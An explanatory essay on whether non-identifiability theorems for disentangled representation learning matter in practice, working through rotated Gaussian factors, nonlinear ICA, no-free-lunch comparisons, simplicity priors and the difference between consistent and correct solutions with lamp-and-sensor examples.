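# Does non-identifiability matter if training keeps choosing among the equivalent solutions?

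## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

A statistical model is non-identifiable when different settings of its parameters give the observed data exactly the same probability distribution, so more data cannot distinguish between them. This old problem in statistics became important in machine learning when researchers began training neural networks on raw observations, such as photographs, hoping to recover the separate quantities behind them, like an object's position, its colour and the lighting. Impossibility theorems show that those quantities cannot be determined from the data alone. But every training run ends in one particular solution, and researchers disagree about how much the theorems matter if training keeps arriving at the same one.

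*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the simplest case, a coin toss. With enough tosses of a real coin, the share of heads determines the model's one parameter, the probability of heads. If a computer program instead draws a number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" when the number is positive, the probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. Heads comes up about 84% of the time whether the mean and standard deviation are both 1 or both 2, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two cases.

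A model with parameters θ is identifiable if θ₁ = θ₂ whenever P_θ₁(x) = P_θ₂(x) for every possible observation x. Researchers often accept a weaker form, identifiability "up to" some harmless ambiguity, such as the order or scale of the recovered quantities. As Hyvärinen and colleagues stress, identifiability is a property of the model, not of the method used to fit it.

### Latent variables and disentanglement

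The hidden number in the coin program is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity from which the observed data arise. A latent variable model has two parts. The prior, p(z), is the distribution of the latent variables z = (z₁, …, z_d). The conditional distribution p(x|z) describes which observations x a given z produces. Averaging over all values of z gives the distribution of what an observer can actually record:

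P(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz.

A model's likelihood is the probability (or probability density) it assigns to the observed data, and much of statistical training searches for parameters that make this likelihood large. Two models with the same P(x) have the same likelihood on every dataset, so they are likelihood-equivalent.

Researchers call the coordinates of z generative factors when they stand for the real quantities behind the data. They usually assume that the factors vary independently, so the prior factorizes as p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). A representation r(x) is a list of numbers that a trained network computes from an observation x. It is disentangled if each coordinate follows one generative factor, and entangled if its coordinates mix several. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) note in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no formal definition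 is widely accepted, but that most share the intuition that a change in one factor should change one coordinate of the representation.

The usual tool for learning such representations without labels is the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder maps an observation x to a distribution q(z|x) over latent values, and the decoder maps a latent value z to a distribution p(x|z) over observations. For a large network, the integral above can't feasibly be computed exactly, so training maximizes a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead. This bound is the average of log p(x|z), which is high when the decoder reconstructs the data well, minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between q(z|x) and the prior p(z), which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian in every coordinate, and researchers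 usually take the mean of q(z|x) as the representation.

### Two Gaussian factors, rotated

Suppose a lamp stands between two light sensors. Let z₁ be the lamp's brightness and z₂ its displacement towards the first sensor. Both are deviations from an average, in units that make each a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and they vary independently. A brighter lamp raises both readings. A shift towards the first sensor raises the first reading and lowers the second. Let the readings be

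x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = 2z₁ − z₂.

Now rotate the two factors by 45 degrees:

ẑ₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Each new variable has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0. They are also jointly Gaussian, so zero covariance means they are independent. The pair (ẑ₁, ẑ₂) therefore has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). This also follows from geometry, because the density of two independent standard Gaussians depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change.

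The decoder can undo the rotation, which gives z₁ = (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/√2 and z₂ = (ẑ₂ − ẑ₁)/√2. Substituting these into the formulas for the readings yields a second model of the same sensors.

| | Latents are brightness and displacement | Latents are the 45-degree mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 2z₁ + z₂ | (ẑ₁ + 3ẑ₂)/√2 |
| Second reading | 2z₁ − z₂ | (3ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/√2 |
| Variance of first reading | 4 + 1 = 5 | (1 + 9)/2 = 5 |
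| Variance of second reading | 4 + 1 = 5 | (9 + 1)/2 = 5 |
| Covariance of the readings | 4 − 1 = 3 | (3 + 3)/2 = 3 |

Means, variances and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two models give the readings the same distribution. Adding the same sensor noise to both models keeps the distributions identical. But the latents differ. If the lamp brightens by one unit without moving, ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ each rise by about 0.71. A network that learned these two coordinates would fit the data perfectly, but neither coordinate would be the brightness.

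Any other angle would have worked as well. Statisticians have long known this as the rotation problem of factor analysis, and Hyvärinen and colleagues give a quick way to predict it by counting. The two sensors' readings give three numbers (two variances and a covariance), but the decoder has four coefficients to determine. With n variables, there are roughly n²/2 variances and covariances for n² coefficients.

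### The theorem of 2019

Gaussian factors might look like a special case. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that they are not. Their Theorem 1 takes d > 1 latent variables with any distribution P that has a factorized density p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). It then asserts that there are infinitely many bijective (one-to-one and onto) functions f, from the set of possible values of z to itself, with two properties:

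- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for almost every point u and for all i and j;
- P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u.

The first property means that a small change in any one coordinate of z changes every coordinate of f(z), except perhaps on a set of points with probability zero. In the theorem's terms, z and f(z) are completely entangled. The second property means that z and f(z) have the same distribution, as the lamp's factors and their rotated versions did.

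It follows in four steps that an observer of x cannot tell z from f(z).

1. In the original model, nature draws z from p(z) and then x from p(x|z).
2. Set ẑ = f(z). By the second property, ẑ has the same prior density p.
3. Because f is a bijection, ẑ determines z. So define a new decoder that first undoes f and then does what the old one did: p̂(x|ẑ) = p(x | z = f⁻¹(ẑ)).
4. Average the new decoder over the prior. If ẑ follows p, then f⁻¹(ẑ) follows p too, so ∫ p̂(x|ẑ) p(ẑ) dẑ = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz = P(x).

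If a method finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z, the same representation is entangled with respect to ẑ. The model with ẑ fits the data exactly as well as the model with z.

The result is narrower than the word "impossible" suggests. It covers only factorized priors, though Locatello and colleagues expect it to extend to others. It concerns arbitrary generative models and assumes nothing about the structure that real images or sounds may have. It proves that entangled alternatives exist, but not that a given learner ends up at one of them.

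### Why non-Gaussian factors help only when the mixing is linear

When the factors are not Gaussian, an observer can detect a rotation by itself, because the rotated coordinates are no longer independent. For example, if points are spread evenly over a square, rotating them by 45 degrees gives a diamond. At the diamond's left and right corners the vertical coordinate can only be zero, while in the middle it ranges widely. The coordinates therefore depend on each other, even though they are uncorrelated.

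Independent component analysis (ICA), the branch of statistics that recovers independent sources from their mixtures, depends on this fact. In linear ICA the data are x = As, where s is the vector of independent sources and A is an unknown invertible matrix. Forré (2026) proves in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that if at most one source is Gaussian, the distribution of x determines the sources up to their order, scale, sign and a constant shift. The condition cannot be weakened, because with two Gaussian sources the lamp's rotation is possible again.

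Hyvärinen and colleagues explain in two ways why non-Gaussian sources can be recovered. The informal explanation appeals to the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian directions in the data are the unmixed sources. (Excess kurtosis, a measure of shape that is zero for a Gaussian, is −1.2 for a uniform variable and −0.6 for an equally weighted sum of two independent ones.) In the rigorous explanation, an orthogonal matrix A connects two sets of unit-variance variables. If the variables within each set are independent, AᵀDA must be diagonal at every point, where D is the diagonal matrix of second derivatives of the sources' log densities. A Gaussian log density is quadratic, so its second derivative is constant, D is a multiple of the identity, and AᵀDA is diagonal for every rotation. With non-Gaussian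 sources, the entries of D vary from point to point. At a point where they all differ, AᵀDA is diagonal only if A reorders the sources, with possible sign changes.

None of this survives once the mixing may be an arbitrary nonlinear function, because a nonlinear function can turn the factors into Gaussians first. The proof of Theorem 1, which Locatello and colleagues repeat in the journal version of their work (the version with more than 14,000 trained models), does just that. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1. Replace each percentile by the standard Gaussian value at that percentile. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. Then reverse the first two operations, so that every coordinate returns to its original scale. In symbols,

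f(u) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(u)))),

where g maps the factors to percentiles and h maps percentiles to Gaussian values. The infinite supply comes from matrices of the form A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector whose first entry is √α and whose other entries are equal, with one such matrix for every α between 0 and 0.5. For two factors and α ≈ 0.146, the matrix performs the lamp's 45-degree mixing, apart from one flipped sign.

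Two uniform factors with the values 0.5 and 0.9 have Gaussian counterparts of 0 and 1.28. The 45-degree rotation turns these into −0.91 and 0.91, and converting back to percentiles gives 0.18 and 0.82. Raising only the first factor, from 0.5 to 0.6, changes the result to 0.23 and 0.86, so both coordinates move. Over many draws the pairs still fill the square evenly instead of forming a diamond, so their distribution doesn't reveal the rotation.

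Non-Gaussianity is a property of each factor's individual distribution, and a nonlinear function can give a single variable any continuous distribution. Hyvärinen and colleagues conclude that no assumption about the factors' individual distributions can restore identifiability. Linear ICA rules out such a function because the mixing would have to undo it, which would make the mixing nonlinear. Restricting the mixing to matrices removes the entangled alternatives except for rotations, which non-Gaussian sources remove.

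### What was already known

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had established the general result two decades earlier. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998) showed that nonlinear ICA always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing functions are unrestricted, and constructed families of them. It also showed that with two sources and a conformal (angle-preserving) mixing function, the solution is unique up to a rotation. The usual reference is their 1999 journal article, *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis: Existence and Uniqueness Results*. Hyvärinen's summary of that article in his annotated list, *Publications*, says the solution is highly non-unique "if the data has no temporal structure", a condition that is easy to omit.

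*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) groups the counterexamples into two families. One is the Darmois construction, a recipe from the early 1950s that produces independent components from almost any data. The other consists of measure-preserving transformations, functions that rearrange the possible values of the sources without changing their distribution. The Darmois construction implies that, judged by independence alone, any observed variable could count as an independent component, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes as absurd. In the lamp example, the first sensor's raw reading would qualify as a "factor" because some function of the two readings is independent of it.

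The f of Theorem 1 belongs to the measure-preserving family, so the mathematical step from 1999 to 2019 was short. Hyvärinen and colleagues call the later theorem a slight variation on Darmois's construction, and Locatello and colleagues introduce their conclusion with "perhaps unsurprisingly". They claim novelty for explicitly constructing pairs of latent spaces in which every coordinate of one depends on every coordinate of the other. This is stronger than non-uniqueness, since two different solutions could still agree on most factors. Theorem 1 is also more general than traditional nonlinear ICA, which assumes that the sources determine x through an invertible function. It allows any p(x|z), including noisy ones, so it applies directly to the models that people were training.

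Both results assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. Time series, in which each source depends on its own past, can make the nonlinear model identifiable, as Hyvärinen and colleagues review. Data from several environments can also make it identifiable, as *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) notes when it restates the general impossibility.

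### A statement about likelihood and a statement about procedures

People who cite these theorems draw two different conclusions from them, often without separating the two.

Let q be the true distribution of the data and q_θ the distribution under a model with parameters θ. Forré writes the average log-likelihood as −KL(q‖q_θ) − H(q), where H(q) is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model. He derives this identity for linear ICA, but it holds for any model with a density. The divergence is zero when q_θ = q and positive otherwise, so the models that maximize the likelihood are exactly those that reproduce the data distribution. Suppose one such model has a factorized prior over two or more latent variables, and the model class is rich enough to contain its decoder preceded by f⁻¹. Then the likelihood has infinitely many maximizers with latent variables entangled with one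 another.

The other conclusion is about procedures, and the lamp example can illustrate it. Suppose a second room has a lamp beside each sensor. The lamps' brightnesses are independent, and each sensor picks up three times as much light from the near lamp as from the far one. The readings are (ẑ₁ + 3ẑ₂)/√2 and (3ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/√2, as in the right-hand column of the table. In this room, ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are the real factors, and "overall brightness" and "displacement" are the artificial mixtures. The readings have the same distribution in both rooms.

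If a procedure's only information about the room is the sensor readings, its input has the same distribution in both rooms, so its output does too. This holds for any objective, architecture, starting point or optimizer, even if the procedure makes random choices. No representation is disentangled with respect to both pairs of factors, so if the procedure succeeds with probability a in the first room and b in the second, then a + b ≤ 1. A procedure that always succeeds in one room therefore always fails in the other. Other angles of rotation give more rooms, and across N of them the guaranteed success rate is at most 1/N. Unlimited readings do not help. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) make the same point about samples of x in general: z and f(z) are equally plausible even with infinite data.

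Only one of the two conclusions depends on the objective. If a term added to the likelihood scores one of its maximizers above the rest, the new objective has a single best solution, so the statement about many maximizers no longer applies. The statement about the two rooms still applies, because the readings have not changed and the new procedure still returns the same answer in both. Locatello and colleagues therefore ask for inductive biases, meaning anything besides the data that makes a learner prefer one solution to another, in both the model and the dataset. The model needs them so that training finds a particular set of solutions, and the dataset must have a matching structure so that those solutions are the true ones.

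## Do the theorems only ask for an explicit inductive bias?

The impossibility theorems partly resemble the "no free lunch" theorems, a family of results about the limits of learning from examples, but the two kinds of theorem differ in what further data can do. People who say the impossibility theorems are nothing special usually have this resemblance in mind. They commonly argue that no learner can generalize from data without assumptions, so a learner of disentangled representations needs assumptions too, and researchers only have to write them down.

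### Wolpert's theorem

In supervised learning, the data are pairs of an input and a label, and the learner must predict the labels of new inputs. David Wolpert published the best-known no-free-lunch theorem for this setting in 1996. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, restates it for a finite set of inputs and a finite set of labels. A "target" is the true rule that connects the two. The learner receives a training set d, and its score is its expected error on inputs that do not occur in d. If all targets are equally likely, then any two algorithms A and B have the same expected error Φ on those inputs, at least for common ways of counting errors:

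E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B).

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labelings. Suppose the learner has tasted six of the eight kinds. Four labelings still fit, because each of the two remaining kinds could be tasty or not. Whatever the learner predicts for these two, it is right about both in one labeling, wrong about both in another, and right about one in the other two. Its average error is ½, the same as for guessing. Wolpert's own example is cross-validation, which scientists normally use to choose between algorithms by keeping the one that does best on held-out data. Averaged over all targets, keeping the one that does worst works just as well.

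Critics have mostly attacked the averaging. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that treating all labelings as equally likely amounts to assuming that past bowls reveal nothing about future ones, which already rules out learning. Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform distribution, without recommending it, to show that an algorithm's advantage must come from how well it matches the problems that actually occur. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer a weaker statement that needs no averaging: for every algorithm whose only input is data, there is a situation in which it performs poorly while another such algorithm performs well.

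The two rooms with lamps are an example of this weaker statement. Any procedure that sees only the sensor readings succeeds at most half the time in at least one of the rooms, while a procedure that always returned that room's real factors would succeed there every time. To this extent, people are right to class the impossibility of disentanglement with the no-free-lunch theorems.

### What more data can settle

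The premises of the two theorems differ in several ways.

| | Wolpert's theorem | The disentanglement theorem of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner must find | Labels of unseen inputs | Latent variables behind the observations |
| What the learner observes | Labels of some inputs | Observations, never latent values |
| Setting | Finite sets of inputs and labels | Two or more latent variables with a factorized density |
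| Weighting of possible problems | All targets equally likely | None |
| How the rival answers differ | In labels not yet observed | In the latent variables only |
| Effect of more data | Rules out rival labelings | Rules out no rival |

The usual objection to Wolpert does not apply to the 2019 theorem, because that theorem doesn't average over problems. A critic can still argue that nature rarely produces the entangled alternatives, but needs a reason specific to those alternatives. Pointing out that real data have structure is not enough, since both models of the lamp produce equally structured readings.

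The main difference is in the last row of the table. If the learner tastes a seventh kind of oatmeal, two labelings remain, and after the eighth only one, but even a billion sensor readings leave both rooms possible. Locatello and colleagues make the same contrast in their commentary, using the k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels a new input by a majority vote among the k most similar training examples. As the number of examples grows without limit (with k growing too, but more slowly), its error rate approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve. No method that sees only samples of x has a comparable guarantee for disentanglement.

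The lack of labels doesn't fully explain this difference, because a learner can discover plenty without them. A histogram of the sensor readings, for example, gets arbitrarily close to the true P(x) as the readings accumulate and the bins narrow. The labeling rule and P(x) are both features of the distribution from which the learner's data come, but the choice between z and f(z) is not. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, 2023) states the general rule that if a model is unidentifiable, no estimation method is guaranteed to converge to the truth, even with infinite data.

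### Prior odds that never change

Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. After a dataset D, the odds between two models M₁ and M₂ are

P(M₁|D) / P(M₂|D) = [P(D|M₁) / P(D|M₂)] × [P(M₁) / P(M₂)].

The final factor is the prior odds, or how much more plausible M₁ was than M₂ before anyone saw the data. The factor before it compares the two likelihoods.

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and an observer starts with odds of 9 to 1 that it is fair. If 1,000 tosses produce 600 heads, the likelihood ratio is about 560 million to 1 in favour of the biased coin. The observer's odds become about 60 million to 1 that the coin is biased, so the starting opinion hardly matters any more.

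If two models are likelihood-equivalent, their likelihood ratio is exactly 1 on every dataset. An observer who starts at 9 to 1 in favour of brightness and displacement is still at 9 to 1 after a billion readings. A second observer who starts at 1 to 9 doesn't move either, so collecting more of the same data will never bring the two closer.

This calculation applies to two fully specified models. Data can shift the odds between two families of models with adjustable decoders, because one family may put more of its prior probability on decoders that fit badly. But data doesn't change the odds between a decoder that fits well and its likelihood-equivalent counterpart, so the choice between their latent variables still depends only on the prior.

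In the oatmeal example, the prior odds between two labelings also stay unchanged as long as the labelings agree on every kind tasted so far. But the labelings may disagree about the next bowl. A learner that prefers simple patterns makes a prediction about that bowl, and if the prediction is wrong, the learner's designer can reconsider the preference. Two likelihood-equivalent models make the same predictions about x, so no future sample of x can show that a preference for one of them is mistaken. The reply that "every learner has a bias" is therefore true but incomplete, because in ordinary prediction the data that a learner goes on to collect also test its bias.

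### Why the model and the data both need a bias

If data cannot correct a bias, the bias has to be right from the start, which is why Locatello and colleagues place requirements on the dataset as well as the model. A training program with a built-in bias toward brightness and displacement is useful only to someone who has reason to believe they are in the first room.

Structure in the data is also useless to a learner that ignores it. Suppose brightness drifts slowly while displacement jumps from moment to moment. The order of the readings then carries information about which coordinates are the real factors. A program that shuffles the readings and treats them as independent draws discards this information.

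Making the bias explicit at least lets people discuss whether the dataset fits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend ordinary learning algorithms along these lines. They argue that many are better understood as having two inputs, the data and a model that the user supplies. The algorithm can then be justified relative to that model, though the user still has to defend the model itself. In Bayesian learning, for instance, if the user's model contains the true distribution and the prior is suitable, the posterior probability concentrates around that distribution as data accumulate.

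This kind of guarantee is too weak for latent variables because it concerns only the distribution of observable data. The model behind a standard VAE is already explicit. It has independent standard Gaussian latents, a decoder network and usually some Gaussian noise. All of these assumptions still hold after the lamp's factors are rotated, so a learner could converge on exactly the right P(x) and still have the wrong factors.

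Hyvärinen and colleagues conclude that the plain VAE resembles principal component analysis, a classical method for compressing data into fewer dimensions. They argue that the low-dimensional surface a VAE finds may be meaningful, but that nothing guarantees the individual coordinates on it are. Their argument is about the model's likelihood, whereas VAE training maximizes a lower bound on the likelihood, which can rank the rotated versions differently. They ask for a model with a proof of identifiability, which is a stronger requirement than an explicit inductive bias.

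### Time structure and auxiliary variables

The drifting lamp shows how such a proof can work. Let each factor's correlation with its own value one step earlier be 0.9 for brightness and 0.1 for displacement, and let the two factors be independent of each other at all times. At any single moment the rotated coordinates ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are still uncorrelated. But the covariance between ẑ₁ now and ẑ₂ one step earlier is

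½(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4.

In the second room, where ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are the independent factors, this covariance would be zero. Sequences of readings therefore have different distributions in the two rooms, even though single readings have the same one. If brightness and displacement both had a correlation of 0.9, the covariance in the first room would also be zero, since ½(0.9 − 0.9) = 0, and the ambiguity would return. Hyvärinen and colleagues state the same condition for linear Gaussian time series in general, that the factors must have different autocorrelations.

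They also review proofs for nonlinear mixing. In one model, each factor depends on its own previous value plus a random disturbance, and the model is identifiable if the dependence is nonlinear or the disturbance is non-Gaussian. Permutation-contrastive learning can then recover the factors by training a network to distinguish real pairs of successive observations from pairs with shuffled times. To do this well, the network has to capture how the data evolve, and the simplest way to describe that is one factor at a time.

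Time is not essential. The more general approach uses an auxiliary variable u, some additional quantity that the researcher observes along with x, such as a class label or the soundtrack of a video. The assumption is that the factors s₁, …, s_d are independent of one another for any given value of u:

p(s|u) = p₁(s₁|u) × … × p_d(s_d|u).

The distributions of the factors must also change sufficiently with u. In the lamp example, u could be the time of day. If the variance of the brightness rises from 1 to 4 in the evening while the variance of the displacement stays at 1, the rotated coordinates then have a covariance of ½(4 − 1) = 1.5. They are independent only in the daytime, so they cannot be the factors the model describes.

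Time-contrastive learning applies this idea to nonlinear mixtures. It divides a recording into segments, trains a network to predict which segment an observation came from, and runs linear ICA on the learned features. With enough sufficiently varied segments, this recovers the original factors, each up to a transformation of its own values. Hyvärinen and colleagues caution that the theory assumes the optimizer finds the best solution, which it may not do in deep learning.

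The argument about prior odds doesn't apply to an assumption of this type, because the assumption changes what counts as data. The learner now observes pairs (x, u), or successive values of x, and the two rooms no longer give these the same distribution, so the likelihood ratio can move away from 1.

The data can also contradict the assumption. With a linear mixture and only two times of day, some pair of coordinates is always uncorrelated at both times, whether or not the assumption is true. With three times of day, there is usually no such pair unless the assumption holds, so the third time makes the assumption testable. But the data could also pass this test if two independent motors drove the lamp and each affected both brightness and displacement. The method would then return the state of the motors instead of brightness and displacement.

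Hyvärinen and colleagues are more hesitant about restricting the decoder instead, for instance to functions that nearly preserve distances. They find it unclear which restrictions on general nonlinear functions would be loose enough to be useful and still guarantee identifiability.

Locatello and colleagues ask for less. They allow that disentanglement may be possible in practice, because the processes behind real data may have structure that a suitable bias could exploit. They want researchers to state and investigate that bias, but do not insist on a proof of identifiability in every case.

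Another option is to provide direct information about the factors. In his doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) reports that labels for 0.01–0.5% of a dataset, even imprecise ones, were enough to train and identify disentangled representations on the seven datasets he considered. For a dataset of 500,000 images, that is 50 to 2,500 labels. The result is encouraging, but labelling requires naming the factors in advance, so it is of little help when the goal is to discover them.

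### Would a preference for simplicity be enough?

Some researchers think one very general bias provides most of the inductive bias that learning needs. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data tend to be simple and that neural networks are biased toward simplicity. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces a given output. Real datasets compress well, even though almost all datasets drawn uniformly at random are incompressible.

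The networks in their experiments also favoured simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into small images and gave them to convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs. The networks still predicted well. The probability that the language model GPT-3 assigned to number sequences fell exponentially as their complexity rose. The smaller GPT-2 favoured simple sequences even before training. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about inductive bias. Wolpert had answered an earlier argument of this kind by saying that a preference for short programs is one more prior, which the theorems allow. The two positions are compatible, since a prior can suit real-world data even if mathematics doesn't require it.

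Goldblum and colleagues write about prediction, but their idea can also be applied to latent variables. Give each model a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest program. One way to program an entangled model is to take the original program and add instructions for undoing f. If f is so complicated that even the shortest program for the entangled model is 1,000 bits longer than the original's, the original model is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times more probable under the prior. Data can't rule out the entangled model, but hardly anyone would take it seriously. A simplicity prior could make nearly all of the theorem's infinitely many alternatives very improbable in the same way.

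Rotations are harder to dismiss because they are easy to describe. Goldblum and colleagues point out, while discussing how to choose an architecture, that rotations take only a few lines of code. Adding a rotation turns a program for either of the lamp's models into a program for the other. The shortest programs for the two models therefore differ in length by at most slightly more than the length of the rotation, and either could be shorter. The first decoder has the coefficients 2, 1, 2 and −1, and the second has 1/√2, 3/√2, 3/√2 and 1/√2. Neither is obviously simpler, and the sum of the squared coefficients, another common measure of simplicity, is 10 for both.

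A difference of ten bits would still mean prior odds of about 1,000 to 1, which sounds decisive. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and a change of language can easily shift the comparison by more than ten bits. In prediction this does little harm. Goldblum and colleagues use a bound on how far a model's true error rate can exceed its error rate on n training examples:

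√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. Ten extra bits in K matter less and less as n grows. Between likelihood-equivalent models, no evidence ever accumulates to outweigh the ten bits, so an arbitrary choice of language could determine which factors the learner reports.

Trying out many models and keeping the best doesn't help either. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone chose among 100 million classifiers using 20,000 validation examples, the gap between validation error and true error would be under 3.4 percentage points with more than 99% probability. This works because each classifier has an error rate to measure, but both of the lamp's models get the same score on held-out sensor readings.

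A more specific preference can do better. Suppose that ten factors each control a separate block of 100 pixels in a 1,000-pixel image, through a linear decoder. The decoder has 1,000 nonzero coefficients. After a rotation that thoroughly mixes the factors, it has 10,000, so a penalty on nonzero coefficients strongly favours the original factors. A penalty on program length does not strongly favour them, because a short program can store the 1,000 coefficients and then apply the rotation. The assumption that each factor affects only a few pixels singles out the original factors here, but it would be false of a factor such as lighting, which affects nearly all of them.

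## Is choosing the same solution every time the same as choosing the right one?

People who doubt that the theorems matter in practice usually point to how training works. The theorems cover every likelihood-equivalent solution, including many that no training run would reach. A real run starts from random weights, follows one optimizer and stops at one solution. The doubters argue that if separate runs keep stopping at the same solution, the ambiguity is harmless.

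The premise about the theorems is true, since Theorem 1 only says that entangled alternatives exist. The premise that runs keep reaching the same solution holds for some combinations of model and optimizer and fails for others. The conclusion depends on what the representation is for. Suppose a team has built a tool that reads one coordinate of a network, and wants to use it on a retrained copy. The tool will work if both runs produce the same coordinates, whatever those coordinates stand for. But a team that wants to measure a lamp's brightness needs a coordinate that follows brightness, and agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that. (A team that only wants to compress the readings needs neither.)

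### Consistent and correct

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) defines the two requirements separately. Let S be the set of parameter settings that minimize a model's expected loss, and let f_θ be the representation that θ produces. Let H be a group of transformations that count as harmless, and let ε be a tolerance.

- The model is statistically identifiable, or consistent, if for any two settings θ and θ′ in S there is an h in H with ‖f_θ − h∘f_θ′‖ ≤ ε.
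- The model is structurally identifiable, or correct, if for every θ in S there is an h in H with ‖h∘f_θ − u‖ ≤ ε, where u(x) is the value of the true factors that makes the observation x most probable.

The double bars stand for the largest distance between two representations over all observations, except a set with probability zero. The tolerance therefore limits the largest distance, not the average.

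Nelson and colleagues mainly use three choices of H: invertible linear maps, rigid transformations (rotations, reflections and shifts), and signed permutations, which only reorder coordinates and flip their signs. The choice can change whether a method counts as correct. Up to rigid transformations, the lamp's brightness and displacement count as the same representation as their 45-degree mixtures, so a method could be correct even if none of its coordinates followed brightness. Signed permutations keep each coordinate matched to one factor. Nelson and colleagues don't expect anyone to remove this last ambiguity, because there is no reason to measure an object's horizontal position from left to right instead of right to left.

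Correctness implies consistency. If two runs, after suitable transformations, are both within δ of the true factors, they are within 2δ of each other. Undoing one of the transformations may stretch this gap, so Nelson and colleagues' bound is 2Cδ, where C limits how much a transformation in H can stretch distances and equals 1 for rotations.

The converse fails because two runs can be close to each other and both far from the truth. Nelson and colleagues illustrate this with a linear regression on a relationship that is not linear. For example, let x range evenly from 0 to 1 and let y = x². With enough data, every least-squares fit gives the line y = x − 1/6, even though the relationship is a curve. Nelson and colleagues add that the regression does correctly identify the straight line nearest to the curve. A consistent method can therefore correctly identify a feature of the data other than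 the one its user wanted.

Consistency generalizes the usual statistical definition of identifiability, while correctness goes back to econometrics. In 1950, Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl asked whether only one structure within a model could have generated the observed distribution, which presupposes that the true structure is in the model. Nelson and colleagues suggest that ICA researchers have often used the two notions interchangeably because few results for linear ICA establish consistency without correctness.

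Both definitions cover all minimizers of the loss and leave out the optimizer. If a loss has many minimizers but the optimizer always reaches the same one, separate runs agree even though the model does not meet the statistical definition. The argument from training also relies on this looser kind of consistency.

### A method that always gives the same wrong answer

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Its answer doesn't depend on a seed. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent factors, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the readings be

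x = U diag(2, 1) Vᵀ s.

From right to left, Vᵀ rotates the factors by 30 degrees, diag(2, 1) doubles the first of the rotated coordinates, and U is another rotation, which turns the result into the two sensor readings. The rotated coordinates are

Vᵀs = (0.87s₁ + 0.50s₂, −0.50s₁ + 0.87s₂).

They are uncorrelated and have variance 1, just like s₁ and s₂, so the covariance matrix of the readings is U diag(4, 1) Uᵀ, which does not contain V. PCA uses only this matrix, so it cannot detect the 30-degree rotation. It finds the two columns of U as its directions, with variances 4 and 1, and after rescaling to unit variance its components are Vᵀs. Because the two variances differ, the directions are unique apart from their signs, so with enough data everyone who runs PCA on these sensors will get the same components.

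The first component takes 0.87², or 75%, of its variance from s₁ and 25% from s₂. If s₁ rises by one unit while s₂ stays fixed, the first component rises by 0.87 and the second falls by 0.50. Both components mix s₁ and s₂, so the solution is wrong even though it is the same every time.

Both rooms fit the same formula, apart from an overall scale. In the room with one lamp, V involves no rotation, and PCA recovers brightness and displacement exactly. In the room with two lamps, V is a 45-degree rotation, and each component takes half its variance from each lamp. PCA performs the same calculation in both rooms and gets the same result. It succeeds in the first room only because the factors there happen to lie along the directions of greatest and least variance.

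For the same reason, even agreement among a thousand runs is no evidence about which room the readings come from. Disagreement is more informative, because if two runs differ by more than a signed permutation, at least one of them must be wrong.

Linear ICA would correct the PCA answer if the factors were non-Gaussian. If both are uniform, for example, the mixture cos(θ)s₁ + sin(θ)s₂ has an excess kurtosis of −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is −0.75 at 30 degrees. An ICA program can rotate the PCA components until their excess kurtosis is as far from zero as possible. The excess kurtosis reaches −1.2 exactly when the program has undone the 30-degree rotation. If the factors are Gaussian, no statistic of independently drawn readings depends on the angle, so nothing can correct the answer.

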